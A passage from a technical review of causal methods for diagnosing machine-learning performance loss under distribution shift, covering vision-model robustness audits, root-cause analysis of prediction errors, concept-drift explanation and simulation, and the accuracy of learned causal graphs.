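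As in AIPW, the second term corrects the errors of the first, and only one of $g$ and $a$ has to be right. With more mechanisms, each step has its own regression and weight, and the estimator is multiply robust, meaning that either the regression or the weight has to be right at each step. To divide a loss of accuracy in this way, an analyst can let $Y$ record whether each prediction was correct.

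The researchers tested this with 1,000 records from each of two simulated scenarios. The table shows the average error in the outcome mechanism's share.

| Models for regression and weights | Regression only | Weighting only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Weights wrong | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Regression wrong | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Both wrong | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
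| Neural networks | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

Weighting alone did worst with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Zhang and colleagues relied on weighting with a method of this type, so the combined estimator would be a natural improvement. It also provides confidence intervals, and the software library DoWhy includes it. But it still needs overlap between the scenarios. Without training flights in ice, the regression would have to extrapolate the classifier's performance in those conditions.

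### Attribution without a graph

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid both the graph and the most extreme weights. Their method, DISDE, compares the relation between inputs and outcome only on inputs that are reasonably common in both scenarios. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the input distributions in training and in the new scenario, it defines a shared distribution proportional to

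$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is small wherever either of them is small. It then moves from the training inputs to the shared inputs, changes the relation between inputs and outcome there, and finally moves to the new inputs. For the drone classifier, 28% of flights in the shared distribution have ice, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.876, then to 0.76 and then to 0.70. The two input steps cost 0.084 together and the change in the outcome costs 0.116, close to the Shapley shares of 0.08 and 0.12.

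The repair most likely to help depends on which of the three losses is large. If the first is large, the new scenario has more of the difficult cases already present in training, and reweighting may help. A large middle loss is a reason to collect new outcomes or add features, and a large final loss is a reason to collect data on cases that were rare or absent in training.

Cai and colleagues tested this advice on models that predict employment from census data. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, most of its loss on the general population came from the final step. Training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first step accounted for more of the loss, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They also trained a model on West Virginia data that left out education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate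 in Maryland, and much of the loss came from the middle step. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An analyst would have to think of education, because neither the method nor a causal graph without education could identify it as the missing variable.

DISDE also showed why a popular technique failed on satellite images. The technique trains a network to extract features that look alike in old and new images. It reduced the loss of accuracy from shifts in those features, but the relation between the features and land use changed more, so the network did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

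DISDE treats all inputs as one block, so it could not have separated age from vital signs in the mortality study. Its results also depend on which variable the analyst conditions on. In the disease test example, conditioning on the test result attributes slightly more than the whole loss to a changed relation between test and disease, which is the same error as the reversed graph makes, but larger. Cai and colleagues also allow conditioning on the outcome, which correctly attributes the whole loss to the frequency of the disease. To choose between the two, the analyst has to know whether the disease causes the test result or the other way round, as when drawing an arrow in a causal graph.

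## Vision models under changing camera and lighting conditions

Physics establishes the direction of many causal relationships in photography. For example, the light in a scene affects the photograph, but not the other way around. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Nathan Drenkow and three colleagues use causal graphs of how images form to estimate how much each camera or lighting factor changes a vision model's performance. Their method requires an analyst to draw the graph from knowledge of the environment, the camera and the processing software, rather than using causal discovery.

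### Why testing one distortion at a time can mislead

The standard test of robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies digital distortions such as blur, noise and fog to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each test image gets only one distortion, at one of five levels of severity. *TESTNAV* (2026) notes that this design cannot capture interactions between distortions that occur together.

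Motion blur, defocus and noise often occur together in photography. In poor light, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs moving objects. It can also open the aperture wider, which puts more of the scene out of focus, or raise the ISO setting, which makes noise more visible. A photograph of a dim street may have all three problems, and changing a setting to reduce one can make another worse.

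Distortions that look alike can also need different remedies. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts distortions by whether they arise in the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing software or data transfer. Blur can come from poor focus, from movement during exposure, or from software that smooths the image. A developer who knows only that a model is sensitive to blur can't tell which of these to fix. Becker and colleagues use "causal" only for a distortion's origin and do not estimate effects.

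Single distortions are still useful for ranking models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models that label every pixel of a street scene and tested them on both digitally distorted images and real photographs of bad weather and night. Across models, average scores on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night. The low correlation for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness distortion makes images lighter. Even a perfect correlation would not identify which camera setting to change.

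### From light to performance

In Drenkow and colleagues' example graph, the imaging factors are lighting, exposure time, ISO and F-stop, which measures the aperture. All four have arrows to the image, and some have arrows to one another. The image has arrows to its label and to the model's prediction, which is a node like those in the section on image and text classifiers. The label and prediction determine the last node, performance, which for a classifier is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

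The arrow from image to label means that bad conditions could also affect performance by confusing the person who labels the image. This cannot happen in the main experiment because the labels were assigned to the original photographs.

The researchers estimate each factor's average causal effect on performance, which for a classifier is the change in accuracy when the factor goes from one value to another. They use the graph to choose an adjustment set, then estimate the effect with an S-learner, the single-model approach described in the section on AIR. Their S-learner is a random forest that uses only the recorded factors, not the image, to predict whether the vision model will be correct. The estimation can run on a laptop and requires no new photographs with the factor set by hand.

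The effect of lighting includes the camera's response, because a darker scene leads to longer exposures or a higher ISO. It can therefore be used to predict what will happen when night falls, while the effect of ISO is useful for predicting what will happen if an engineer overrides that one setting. Suppose darkness lowers a classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the classifier moves from a site where 20% of images are dark to one where 60% are. Accuracy should fall by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, provided that nothing else differs and the new site's cameras respond to darkness in the same way.

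### Checking the estimates against known effects

To check their estimates, Drenkow and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true effects. Public collections often exclude difficult conditions and lack camera settings, so the researchers simulated ten sets of imaging conditions. For each set, they generated a random causal graph of five digital distortions, taken from a list of ten, to stand in for camera factors. Any two distortions had a 50% chance of being connected by an arrow. A program then drew a severity of 0, 1 or 2 for each distortion according to the graph and applied the distortions in causal order to 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

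The researchers tested three classifiers, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, that had not been trained on distorted images. To find a distortion's true effect, they deleted the arrows into it in the causal graph, then set its severity to 0 for every image and then to 1, regenerating the other distortions' severities each time. They then compared the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of images.

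The estimates differed from the true effects by 0.76 to 0.91 percentage points on average, depending on the classifier. One step of distortion typically lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, so the average error was about a tenth of the effect. The largest error was 2.9 points.

The true effects also show how testing distortions separately can mislead. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when a distortion is added at its lowest level.

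| | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise alone | 12.4 | 29.1 | 10.8 |
| Low contrast alone | 7.2 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Impulse noise among five distortions | 12.5 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Low contrast among five distortions | 22.5 | 27.2 | 17.1 |

Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) reduces the accuracy of all three classifiers more than low contrast does when each distortion is tested alone, but low contrast does more harm when both belong to the same set of five distortions. A developer who tests ResNet50 on one distortion at a time might therefore work on noise, even though low contrast reduces accuracy more than twice as much within the set.

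This is partly because ResNet50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly but only 33.4% of images with this mixture, so noise can reduce its accuracy by less. A distortion's effect can also include changes in other distortions that depend on it. For both reasons, an effect measured at one site may not hold at another. Impulse noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy by between 6.3 and 12.5 points across the eight graphs that included it.

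### Rendered scenes with camera settings

A further experiment used factors closer to those of a real camera. In Blender, a 3D graphics program, the researchers rendered scenes of simple objects from the CLEVR dataset at different light levels, exposures and apertures. They also varied the number of rendering cycles, since fewer cycles make the image grainier, as sensor noise does. They drew arrows from light to exposure and aperture, from exposure to aperture, and from exposure and aperture to the number of cycles.

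Six models that divide an image into objects were scored by the overlap between their outlines and the true ones. Two of them, GNM and SPAIR, had almost the same average score, 57.8 and 57.5 out of 100. But the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR, so SPAIR would be the safer choice for a site where the light varies. In a separate test of three models that track motion between video frames, the effects were nearly identical for all three, and defocus did the most harm, so changing the camera would help more than changing the model.

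These rendered results are weaker evidence than the first experiment because the researchers did not check them against known effects. The strengths of the arrows were also random, and the one from light to exposure happened to be weak, whereas a camera on automatic exposure adjusts closely to the light.

### Wrong arrows and missing factors

Drawing the graph from physics fixes the direction of every arrow into the image, so sampling error cannot reverse it. Arrows between the camera settings are less certain because they depend on how the camera sets exposure. In aperture-priority mode, the photographer chooses the aperture and the camera then chooses an exposure time. In shutter-priority mode, the order is reversed. A graph that is right for one mode may therefore be wrong for another, even though the physics of the lens is the same.

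Drenkow and colleagues tested how much mistakes in the causal graph matter by repeating their estimates with up to four arrows removed or added. Missing arrows increased the average error by at most 0.44 percentage points, and added arrows by at most 0.04.

Added arrows do little harm. An analyst who adjusts for a factor's supposed parents still adjusts for all the real ones, and never for the factor's effects, because an arrow from an effect back to the factor would complete a cycle. Missing arrows can remove a confounder from the adjustment set. A random graph of five factors has only about five arrows on average, so an analyst who misses four often makes almost no adjustment. The error still rose very little, which suggests that confounding was weak in these simulations. The experiment did not test reversed arrows or missing factors.

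A missing factor could distort the estimate much more. Suppose a company's old cameras take worse pictures and more often use a high ISO setting. If nobody recorded which camera took each image, the estimated effect of ISO will include some of the accuracy lost to the old cameras. In the same way, AIR's estimated effect of a base could include the effect of better target information.

The subject of a photograph can have the same effect. Photographers use short exposures for sport and long ones for landscapes, and a classifier may find one subject harder than the other. In the main simulation, the distortions did not depend on the subject, so it could not have this effect.

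An experiment with a real camera shows how much an unlisted factor can affect a classifier's accuracy. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a benchmark of 1,000 printed images photographed under different lights and camera settings, and Lens, a method that chooses the camera settings that make a classifier most confident. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 of those images were printed and photographed in four set-ups that differed only in print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, average accuracy over 12 classifier configurations ranged from 53.9% for small prints without zoom to 87.6% for large prints with zoom.

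For those 20 images in the original benchmark, Lens had an accuracy of 49.0% and automatic exposure 28.4%. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Twenty images are too few to establish such small differences, but Lens's advantage of about 20 points had disappeared. Yuan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including print quality and differences between cameras. They also suggest that the original camera may have made the picture too dark because it set its exposure for the whole frame, including a large white page around a small picture.

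Print size does not confound comparisons within a benchmark where it is constant. But it can change how strongly light and exposure affect the classifier's predictions, so an estimate from one set-up may be wrong for another. A graph with only light, exposure, aperture and ISO would not show this.

### What a learned graph would need

Learning such a graph would require the camera settings for each image. Cameras usually store exposure time, F-number and ISO in the image file as EXIF tags, but publishers of public datasets often remove them for reasons such as privacy or storage. The records should also include focal length, camera model, exposure mode, the area over which the camera measured light, and any later processing. EXIF tags do not cover everything, so somebody would also have to record weather, subject, distance and movement, and measure the light independently of the camera.

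Image quality scores computed from the pixels are a poor substitute for this information. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) used four such scores to predict whether a classifier would be right about an image from ImageNet-C. The AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

Even complete records may not be enough if the camera always works automatically. To give every image the same brightness, it must keep

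$$\frac{\text{light} \times \text{exposure time} \times \text{ISO}}{(\text{F-number})^2}$$

constant. Light, exposure time and F-number then determine ISO exactly. Among images that agree on those three, ISO does not vary, so an analyst who adjusts for them has nothing to compare. PC could also find ISO independent of performance given the other three and remove the edge between them, even though a higher ISO makes the noise more visible. This violates faithfulness, much as the autopilot does when it holds a drone at constant altitude.

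Deliberately varying the light and camera settings solves this problem. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-ES, which varied real light and camera settings instead of imitating them digitally, but the light was only on or off. For ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek and colleagues photographed every print under six lighting conditions with all 27 combinations of three ISO settings, three shutter speeds and three apertures. Light and settings vary independently across the resulting 162,000 images, so researchers can compare their effects without adjustment.

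Because of the same independence, a discovery algorithm would find no arrows from light to the camera settings, although light does affect the settings when the camera is on automatic. The benchmark also contains 30,000 images taken with automatic exposure, which could reveal those arrows if the settings the camera chose were recorded. An analyst could pool both kinds of image, with exposure mode as the context variable, and use tiers to order the variables as light, then settings, then performance.

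## Models watched over time: tracing errors, explaining drift and simulating it

The camera experiments compared conditions that researchers had chosen in advance. A model in daily use also meets changes that nobody planned, and one fault can alter many variables. Suppose a temperature sensor controls the de-icing heater on a drone's wings. The causal graph is

outside temperature → reading → heater → ice → fuel use,

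with a further arrow from outside temperature to ice. As the sensor fails, it registers less of the cold: at −10 °C it used to read −10 and now reads −6. The heater runs less, more ice forms and fuel use rises. Four variables have new distributions, but only the mechanism of the reading has changed. A model that predicts fuel use from the reading now makes larger errors, because flights with a given reading are colder than before.

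Three methods give different information about such a fault. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) traces a single large error to its source with a method called CD-RCA. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mechanisms that changed over a period (concept drift is the usual name for distribution shift over time). *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulates a change before it happens. The outputs in the table are invented.

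| Method | When to use it | Output for the failing sensor |
|---|---|---|
| CD-RCA | After a flight with an unusually large error | The reading accounts for 6.1 of the error's outlier score of 6.9 |
| Causal explanation of drift | After many flights, some from before the change | Time → reading, with outside temperature as the reading's other cause |
| Causal drift simulation | Before the sensor fails | The model becomes unacceptable once the sensor registers less than 70% of the cold |

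### Tracing one large error

Yokoyama and colleagues set out CD-RCA for independent records and then adapt it to time series. They apply it to models that forecast a numerical quantity, not to classifiers. The method treats the prediction error, $r = Y - \hat Y$, as a variable in the causal graph:

1. Record the inputs, the target and the error during normal operation, and learn a causal graph of them all.
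2. Model each variable as a function of its parents plus independent noise, and fit a distribution to the noise.
3. Compute the outlier score of the error under investigation, $S(r^*) = -\log P\{\tau(r) \ge \tau(r^*)\}$, where $\tau$ can be the distance from the average error.
4. Calculate each variable's noise in the outlying record, which is the part of its value that its parents do not explain.
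5. Replace the noise of different sets of variables with random draws from their normal distributions, see how rare so large an error becomes, and divide the score among the variables by Shapley values.

Suppose one normal flight in 1,000 has an error as large as the one under investigation, so the score is ln 1,000 = 6.9. The reading was 4 degrees higher than expected from the outside temperature, and gusts of wind raised fuel use slightly. An error this large occurs in one simulation in 400 if an analyst redraws only the reading's noise, and in one simulation in two if the analyst redraws only the noise in fuel use. The reading's share is the average of ln 400 and ln 1,000 − ln 2, which is 6.1, and fuel use gets the remaining 0.8. The heater and ice get nothing, although their values were also unusual, because they responded normally to their causes.

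*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) had already used Shapley values to attribute outliers, but its method requires a known DAG. Yokoyama and colleagues instead learn the graph, and in their experiments they do this with PCMCI, a version of PC for time series. They assume that the system's mechanisms do not change over time, that noise is additive, and that there are no hidden common causes.

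In their main simulation, $X_1$ and $X_3$ affect $X_2$, which affects the target. The researchers added 20 to $X_1$, whose noise normally lies between 0 and 1. In 50 trials, CD-RCA identified $X_1$ as the source. Five baselines almost never did: LIME, three other attribution methods and the z-score, which measures how far each variable is from its average. Most of them picked $X_2$, the best predictor of the target.

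An anomaly of 20 is easy to notice. In further simulations, the attribution was usually reliable only if the anomaly exceeded the average noise of 0.5. It also did badly when the source had little effect on the target. In one of these simulations, raising the source by 1 normally changed the target by only about 0.02, so the source probably could not have made the target unusual.

Yokoyama and colleagues also tested the attribution step on graphs with one, two or three wrong edges. Its accuracy was 66%, 85% or 99%, depending on the size of the anomaly, and was almost the same for each number of wrong edges. But the researchers only added edges to the true graph and did not remove or reverse any, and a regression can give an unnecessary parent a weight close to zero. In this test, they also attributed outliers in the target instead of prediction errors.

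The test of CD-RCA on real data uses the Taisetsu Dam in Hokkaido, Japan. A model trained on hourly data from 2019 to 2021 forecast the flow of water into the dam one hour ahead, using past inflow and 21 estimates of soil water around seven rainfall stations. For the five largest errors in 2022, CD-RCA gave the highest scores to soil water at two stations upstream of the dam, which is geographically plausible. The z-score, which needs no graph, ranked the same two stations highest. It ranked a station that is not upstream third, while CD-RCA ranked the inflow itself third. Nobody knows the true causes of these errors, so the test is only weak evidence that the causal method is better.

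The choice of normal period also matters. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) argues that outlier scores of this kind require knowing the normal noise distributions, which is hard in biomedicine. If the sensor was already failing when the drone's records began, CD-RCA would treat its faulty readings as normal.

### Finding the mechanism that drifted

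One way to explain drift is to train a model to predict when each record was made and then examine which features it uses. Komnick and colleagues extend this approach by replacing the model with a causal graph that includes time. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Add the time of each record to the data as a variable.
2. Learn a causal graph, in their experiments with PC.
3. Return the children of time, which are the variables whose mechanisms changed.
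4. Return the children's other parents and all their ancestors, which may matter for a repair.

They assume that no variable in the data affects time and that the graph is a correct and faithful causal model. They prove that time has a child exactly when there is drift, and that its children are the smallest set of variables whose mechanisms must change to reproduce the data of any earlier period. In the drone example, time's only child is the reading. The heater, ice and fuel use also changed, but they are downstream of the reading, so their mechanisms don't have to change.

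The other parents matter because a repair that ignores them can cause a new problem. Suppose an engineer feeds the heater last year's readings in random order. The readings then have their old distribution, but the heater no longer responds to the weather. The repair has to restore the readings' dependence on outside temperature, as a new sensor would.

Komnick and colleagues note that simpler feature selection gives nearly the same answer. The features that provide unique information about a record's date are the children of time and the children's other parents. Here, these are the reading and the outside temperature, because a reading of −6 at −10 °C shows the sensor had begun to fail. Feature selection alone would not identify which of the two had changed.

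For their tests, the researchers simulated data from causal models of two public datasets, one on US adults' incomes and one on Portuguese school students. They changed one or more mechanisms at a set point in each data stream, and ran each scenario ten times.

| Scenario | Changed variables | Runs that linked time to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| More women in technical jobs | Occupation | 9 of 10 |
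| Inflation | Capital gains, capital losses, income | 8 of 10 |
| Extra support for girls | School support | 10 of 10 |

A fourth scenario, with extra support for boys, gave similar results. PC never linked time to an unrelated variable, even though it recovered the rest of the graphs poorly. On the original income data, it got 19 of 38 arrows right, reversed nine and missed ten. On the student data, it got eight of 26 right, reversed 16, missed two and added three false ones.

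The two findings are compatible, because identifying the neighbours of the time variable depends mainly on tests that involve time. But a list of ancestors depends on arrows throughout the graph, so it is less reliable when most of them are reversed. In the inflation scenario, PC also had trouble directing the edges connected to the time variable. An analyst can avoid this by forbidding arrows into time, as CD-NOD does with its context variable.

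These were strong, abrupt changes in simulated data, and the researchers did not compare their method with other ways of explaining drift. The method explains changes in the data, not in a model's performance, so an analyst would still need to estimate how much the change has reduced the model's accuracy.

### Weakening a mechanism until the classifier fails

Lafrance and colleagues estimate how far a mechanism can drift before a classifier becomes unacceptable. They build a "digital twin", a causal model that generates artificial records resembling the real ones. Their classifier predicts whether people in the technology industry have sought treatment for a mental health condition, from a survey with 23 variables. They proceed as follows:

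1. Learn a DAG with PC, on the condition that nothing causes age, gender, self-employment or family history, and that treatment has no effects.
2. Fit a linear regression for each numerical variable with parents and a logistic regression for each categorical one.
3. Check that the simulated records match the real ones in their covariances, in the distribution of each variable and in the classifier's performance.
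4. Multiply a chosen coefficient by $1+\delta$, generate new records and test the unchanged classifier on them. Repeat with larger changes until performance falls below a chosen limit.

The method assumes faithfulness, the causal Markov condition, linear mechanisms, no cycles and no hidden common causes. The twin passed all the checks, and the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) was 0.796 on both real and simulated data. The same procedure recovered every arrow in the known causal graph of a synthetic dataset.

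In the main scenario, people whose condition interferes with their work increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking professional help. The researchers weakened the link from interference to treatment by up to 50% in 20 steps and required a precision of at least 0.7. They used a moving average to estimate the breaking point at $\delta \approx -0.35$. Over 50 repeated simulations, the breaking point averaged −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.21.

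Lafrance and colleagues rightly call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. In one series of separate tests, precision was 0.644 at $\delta = -0.30$ but 0.717 at $-0.35$, so precision was above the limit at the supposed breaking point. The interval also covers only random variation between simulated samples, not errors in the twin. Four versions of the graph gave breaking points between $-0.30$ and $-0.40$, but the scenario requires an arrow from interference to treatment, so this comparison does not test whether that arrow is correct. Respondents answered the survey only once, which makes it hard to establish whether interference or treatment came first.

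The meaning of the feature is another problem. The survey asked only respondents with a condition about interference, and the researchers treated missing answers as a separate category. Part of the strong link may therefore reflect only the difference between people with a condition and those without one, and a trend towards self-treatment would not weaken that part.

The researchers compared the simulation with several kinds of monitoring.

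| Monitor | Result as the link weakened |
|---|---|
| Largest change in any input's distribution | Alarms at 14 of 21 steps, starting while precision was still 0.78 |
| Reconstruction error over all inputs | No alarm |
| Precision, with outcomes known at once | First alarm at $\delta = -0.15$ |
| Precision, with outcomes a week late | First alarm at $\delta = -0.25$ |
| Precision, with outcomes a month late | No alarm during the simulation |

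Lafrance and colleagues conclude that input monitors raised no alarm at the breaking point, but the first row contradicts this. They attribute the alarms in that row to sampling noise, which is plausible because the alarms did not follow the amount of drift. A test of individual features also flagged age at eight of the 21 steps. Age did not drift, so the twin's ages probably differ slightly from the survey's.

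Monitoring the inputs could not have reliably detected this drift, because the scenario changes only the outcome's mechanism and the outcome affects none of the inputs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated data streams. Changing the outcome's mechanism left the inputs' distribution unchanged but altered their relation to the outcome, which usually reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell less when the inputs included effects of the outcome, because a classifier could still rely on those.

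In the survey, SHAP would have drawn attention to the right feature, work interference, which had a SHAP score six times the next highest. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links of the five highest-ranked features, and only work interference brought precision below the limit. They present this as information that SHAP cannot provide, but the simulation mainly adds an estimate of how much weakening the classifier can tolerate.

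They also compared drift with randomly shuffling the answers about interference. Precision fell to 0.545 when they shuffled every answer and to 0.688 when they weakened the link by half. Shuffling destroys the feature's links to all other variables, so the two changes differ in strength as well as realism.

Scaling coefficients can represent the failing sensor, because a reading of −6 at −10 °C corresponds to $\delta = -0.4$, but it cannot represent every fault. If a sensor began to read 3 degrees too high at every temperature, scaling would not reproduce the fault, because the twin's offset is zero and stays zero when multiplied. The analyst would have to add the 3-degree offset to the twin directly.

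### Time lags and loops

Effects take time to spread. If the sensor fails at 9:00, ice may build up by 9:20 and fuel use may rise by 9:40, so an analyst who compares only simultaneous values could miss the connection. CD-RCA therefore treats each variable at each time lag as a separate variable, applies its usual steps, and adds up each original variable's shares across lags. The separate shares for each lag could help show when the trouble began.

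This greatly increases computation. Ten variables with lags of up to five steps become 60 variables, which have more than $10^{18}$ subsets. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that exact Shapley values are infeasible in such settings and approximates them. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) instead uses integrated gradients, which add up small changes in the outlier score as the noise moves from a normal value to the observed one.

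Yokoyama and colleagues also treat records as approximately independent if they are further apart than the longest lag. In their main simulation, the longest lag in the equations is one step, but values of $X_1$ two steps apart have a correlation of 0.64. Tests that ignore this correlation will find too many edges.

*Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series* (Han et al., 2025) presents a method that learns Granger-causal links, which exist when the past of one series helps to predict another. The method then flags series whose external disturbances depart from normal. A Granger-causal link can also come from a hidden common cause, such as storms that affect ice before they affect fuel use.

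Lags also let a causal graph represent feedback. Suppose a heater warms a sensor, and the heater turns down when the sensor's reading rises. A DAG without time steps cannot represent this, because the reading and the heater would form a cycle. Lags remove the cycle because the reading at 9:00 affects the heater at 9:01, which affects the reading at 9:02. This works only if the records are frequent enough, since hourly averages would merge these steps again. A twin built from a one-time survey cannot represent such a loop.

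### Predictions that change outcomes

A prediction can also affect the outcome. Suppose a classifier warns that a drone will run low on fuel, and the crew shortens the flight. The drone returns with fuel to spare, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If crews start to act on warnings more often, the classifier's measured precision will fall even though the weather, sensors and engines have not changed. An analyst using a graph without an arrow from prediction to outcome would blame the wrong cause. Retraining on the new records would then train the classifier to label such flights safe.

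Ordinary records do not easily reveal this effect, because warnings go mostly to risky flights. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random while collecting data, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and testing whether the outcomes differ between the two groups. If the outcome rates are $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, with average $m$, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group comes to

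$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

for a test at the 5% level. If 50% of flights run low on fuel without a warning and 40% do with one, this gives 190 flights per group. With that number, however, the expected test result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 390 flights per group. Random warnings may also be unethical if a missing warning could cause a crash. In addition, the test compares overall averages, so it could miss warnings that help some flights and harm others.

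*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares six procedures for monitoring models that create feedback, each pairing one of three performance criteria with one of two data sources. The choice of criterion affects how quickly a procedure detects a decline in performance and what assumptions it requires.

### Drift too gradual to date

Komnick and colleagues' test streams changed at a single point, but many faults have no clear start. Barboza and colleagues distinguish incremental drift, in which a mechanism changes a little at each step, from gradual drift, in which old and new mechanisms coexist for a time. In a fleet of drones, drift is incremental if every sensor loses a little sensitivity each week, and gradual if sensors fail completely one after another.

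CD-RCA can miss incremental drift if the analyst keeps updating the normal period. Suppose the sensor loses 1% of its sensitivity each week, which is 0.1 degrees at −10 °C, and its normal noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. An analyst who refits the model every four weeks will see a change of at most 0.4 degrees, which is within the normal noise. After a year, the reading would be off by 5.2 degrees relative to a fixed reference period, which is more than ten standard deviations.

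If a graph includes time, the analyst does not need a starting date, because any dependence on time counts as drift. But Komnick and colleagues used a test for categorical data, which would require the analyst to divide time into periods. Long periods can hide when a change happened, and short ones contain few records. Barboza and colleagues cite research showing that dividing time into periods can itself create apparent drift.

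Slowly varying data can also produce false arrows from time. If hourly readings have a correlation of 0.9 with the previous hour's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional hour, 1,900 readings estimate the average only as precisely as 100 independent ones. A test that treats them all as independent will often mistake an ordinary warm spell for drift. Seasons cause a similar problem. If the sensor fades between July and January, time will have arrows to both outside temperature and the sensor reading. Comparing the same months in different years would remove the arrow to outside temperature.

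Simulation measures drift by its size, so it avoids the problem of dating the drift. To turn a breaking point into a date, an analyst needs to know the rate of change. If the link in the mental health example weakened by one percentage point a month, the interval from −0.21 to −0.44 would mean that the classifier would reach its breaking point in 21 to 44 months.

The twin can also become outdated. Barboza and colleagues used CD-NOD to learn a graph from half of a dataset on electricity prices, and generated artificial training records from it. When true outcomes arrived 100 records late, adding 100 artificial records raised one classifier's accuracy on the next 100 real records from 71.8% to 80.8%. Adding 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%, probably because the artificial records reflected relationships that no longer held.

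## How far learned graphs can be trusted

Komnick and colleagues could count the arrows that PC reversed because they knew the true graph. A hospital or a drone unit does not have the true graph, so it has to rely on how accurately the algorithm has recovered known graphs, and on indirect checks of its own graph.

### Counting the errors in a graph

The most common measure of error is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Precision is the share of learned arrows that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows that the algorithm found, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

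Suppose the true graph is temperature → ice ← humidity and ice → fuel use → success. An algorithm reverses the arrow between fuel use and success and adds a false one from temperature to fuel use. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is 2, one for each error. Three of the five learned arrows are correct, so precision is 0.60, and three of the four true arrows are present, so recall is 0.75. Under the scoring rules in *CauTion* (2026), a study of language models in causal discovery, the reversed arrow lowers both precision and recall because it counts as both a false arrow and a missing one.

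SHD treats these two errors as equally bad. Extra arrows usually do little harm, as in the camera experiments, but the reversed arrow implies that fuel use has no effect on success. Some researchers capture this difference with the structural intervention distance (SID). *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) describes SID as essentially counting the intervention distributions that one would infer wrongly from the graph.

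### Variance as a clue in simulated data

Researchers test discovery algorithms mostly on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that some methods did well in these tests because variance tends to increase from cause to effect in the data. This happens because simulations usually make each variable a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. In a chain of four variables where every weight and noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order.

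Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which resembled those in earlier papers. In a real dataset of protein measurements it was 0.57, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

They also wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS on the simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, which does not alter any causal relation, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. PC does not have this problem because partial correlations do not depend on units. Anyone who uses a method based on squared error can rerun it on rescaled data and distrust any arrows that change direction.

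Rescaling does not make a simulation entirely fair. In the chain of four variables, the correlations between neighbours still increase in the causal direction, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87.

In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on a wider range of problems. They built 1,000 systems with synthetic graphs, 100 modelled on operational processes and 100 based on scientific equations, and added real datasets with published graphs. The ranking of methods changed substantially between these groups, and success on the synthetic graphs did not reliably carry over to the others. Some methods are neural networks already trained on many simulated systems, so their high scores may partly reflect a test that resembles the training data. For this reason, Li and colleagues designed the benchmark so that new systems can be added over time, and initially released only half of the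 current ones.

### Physical devices with known causes

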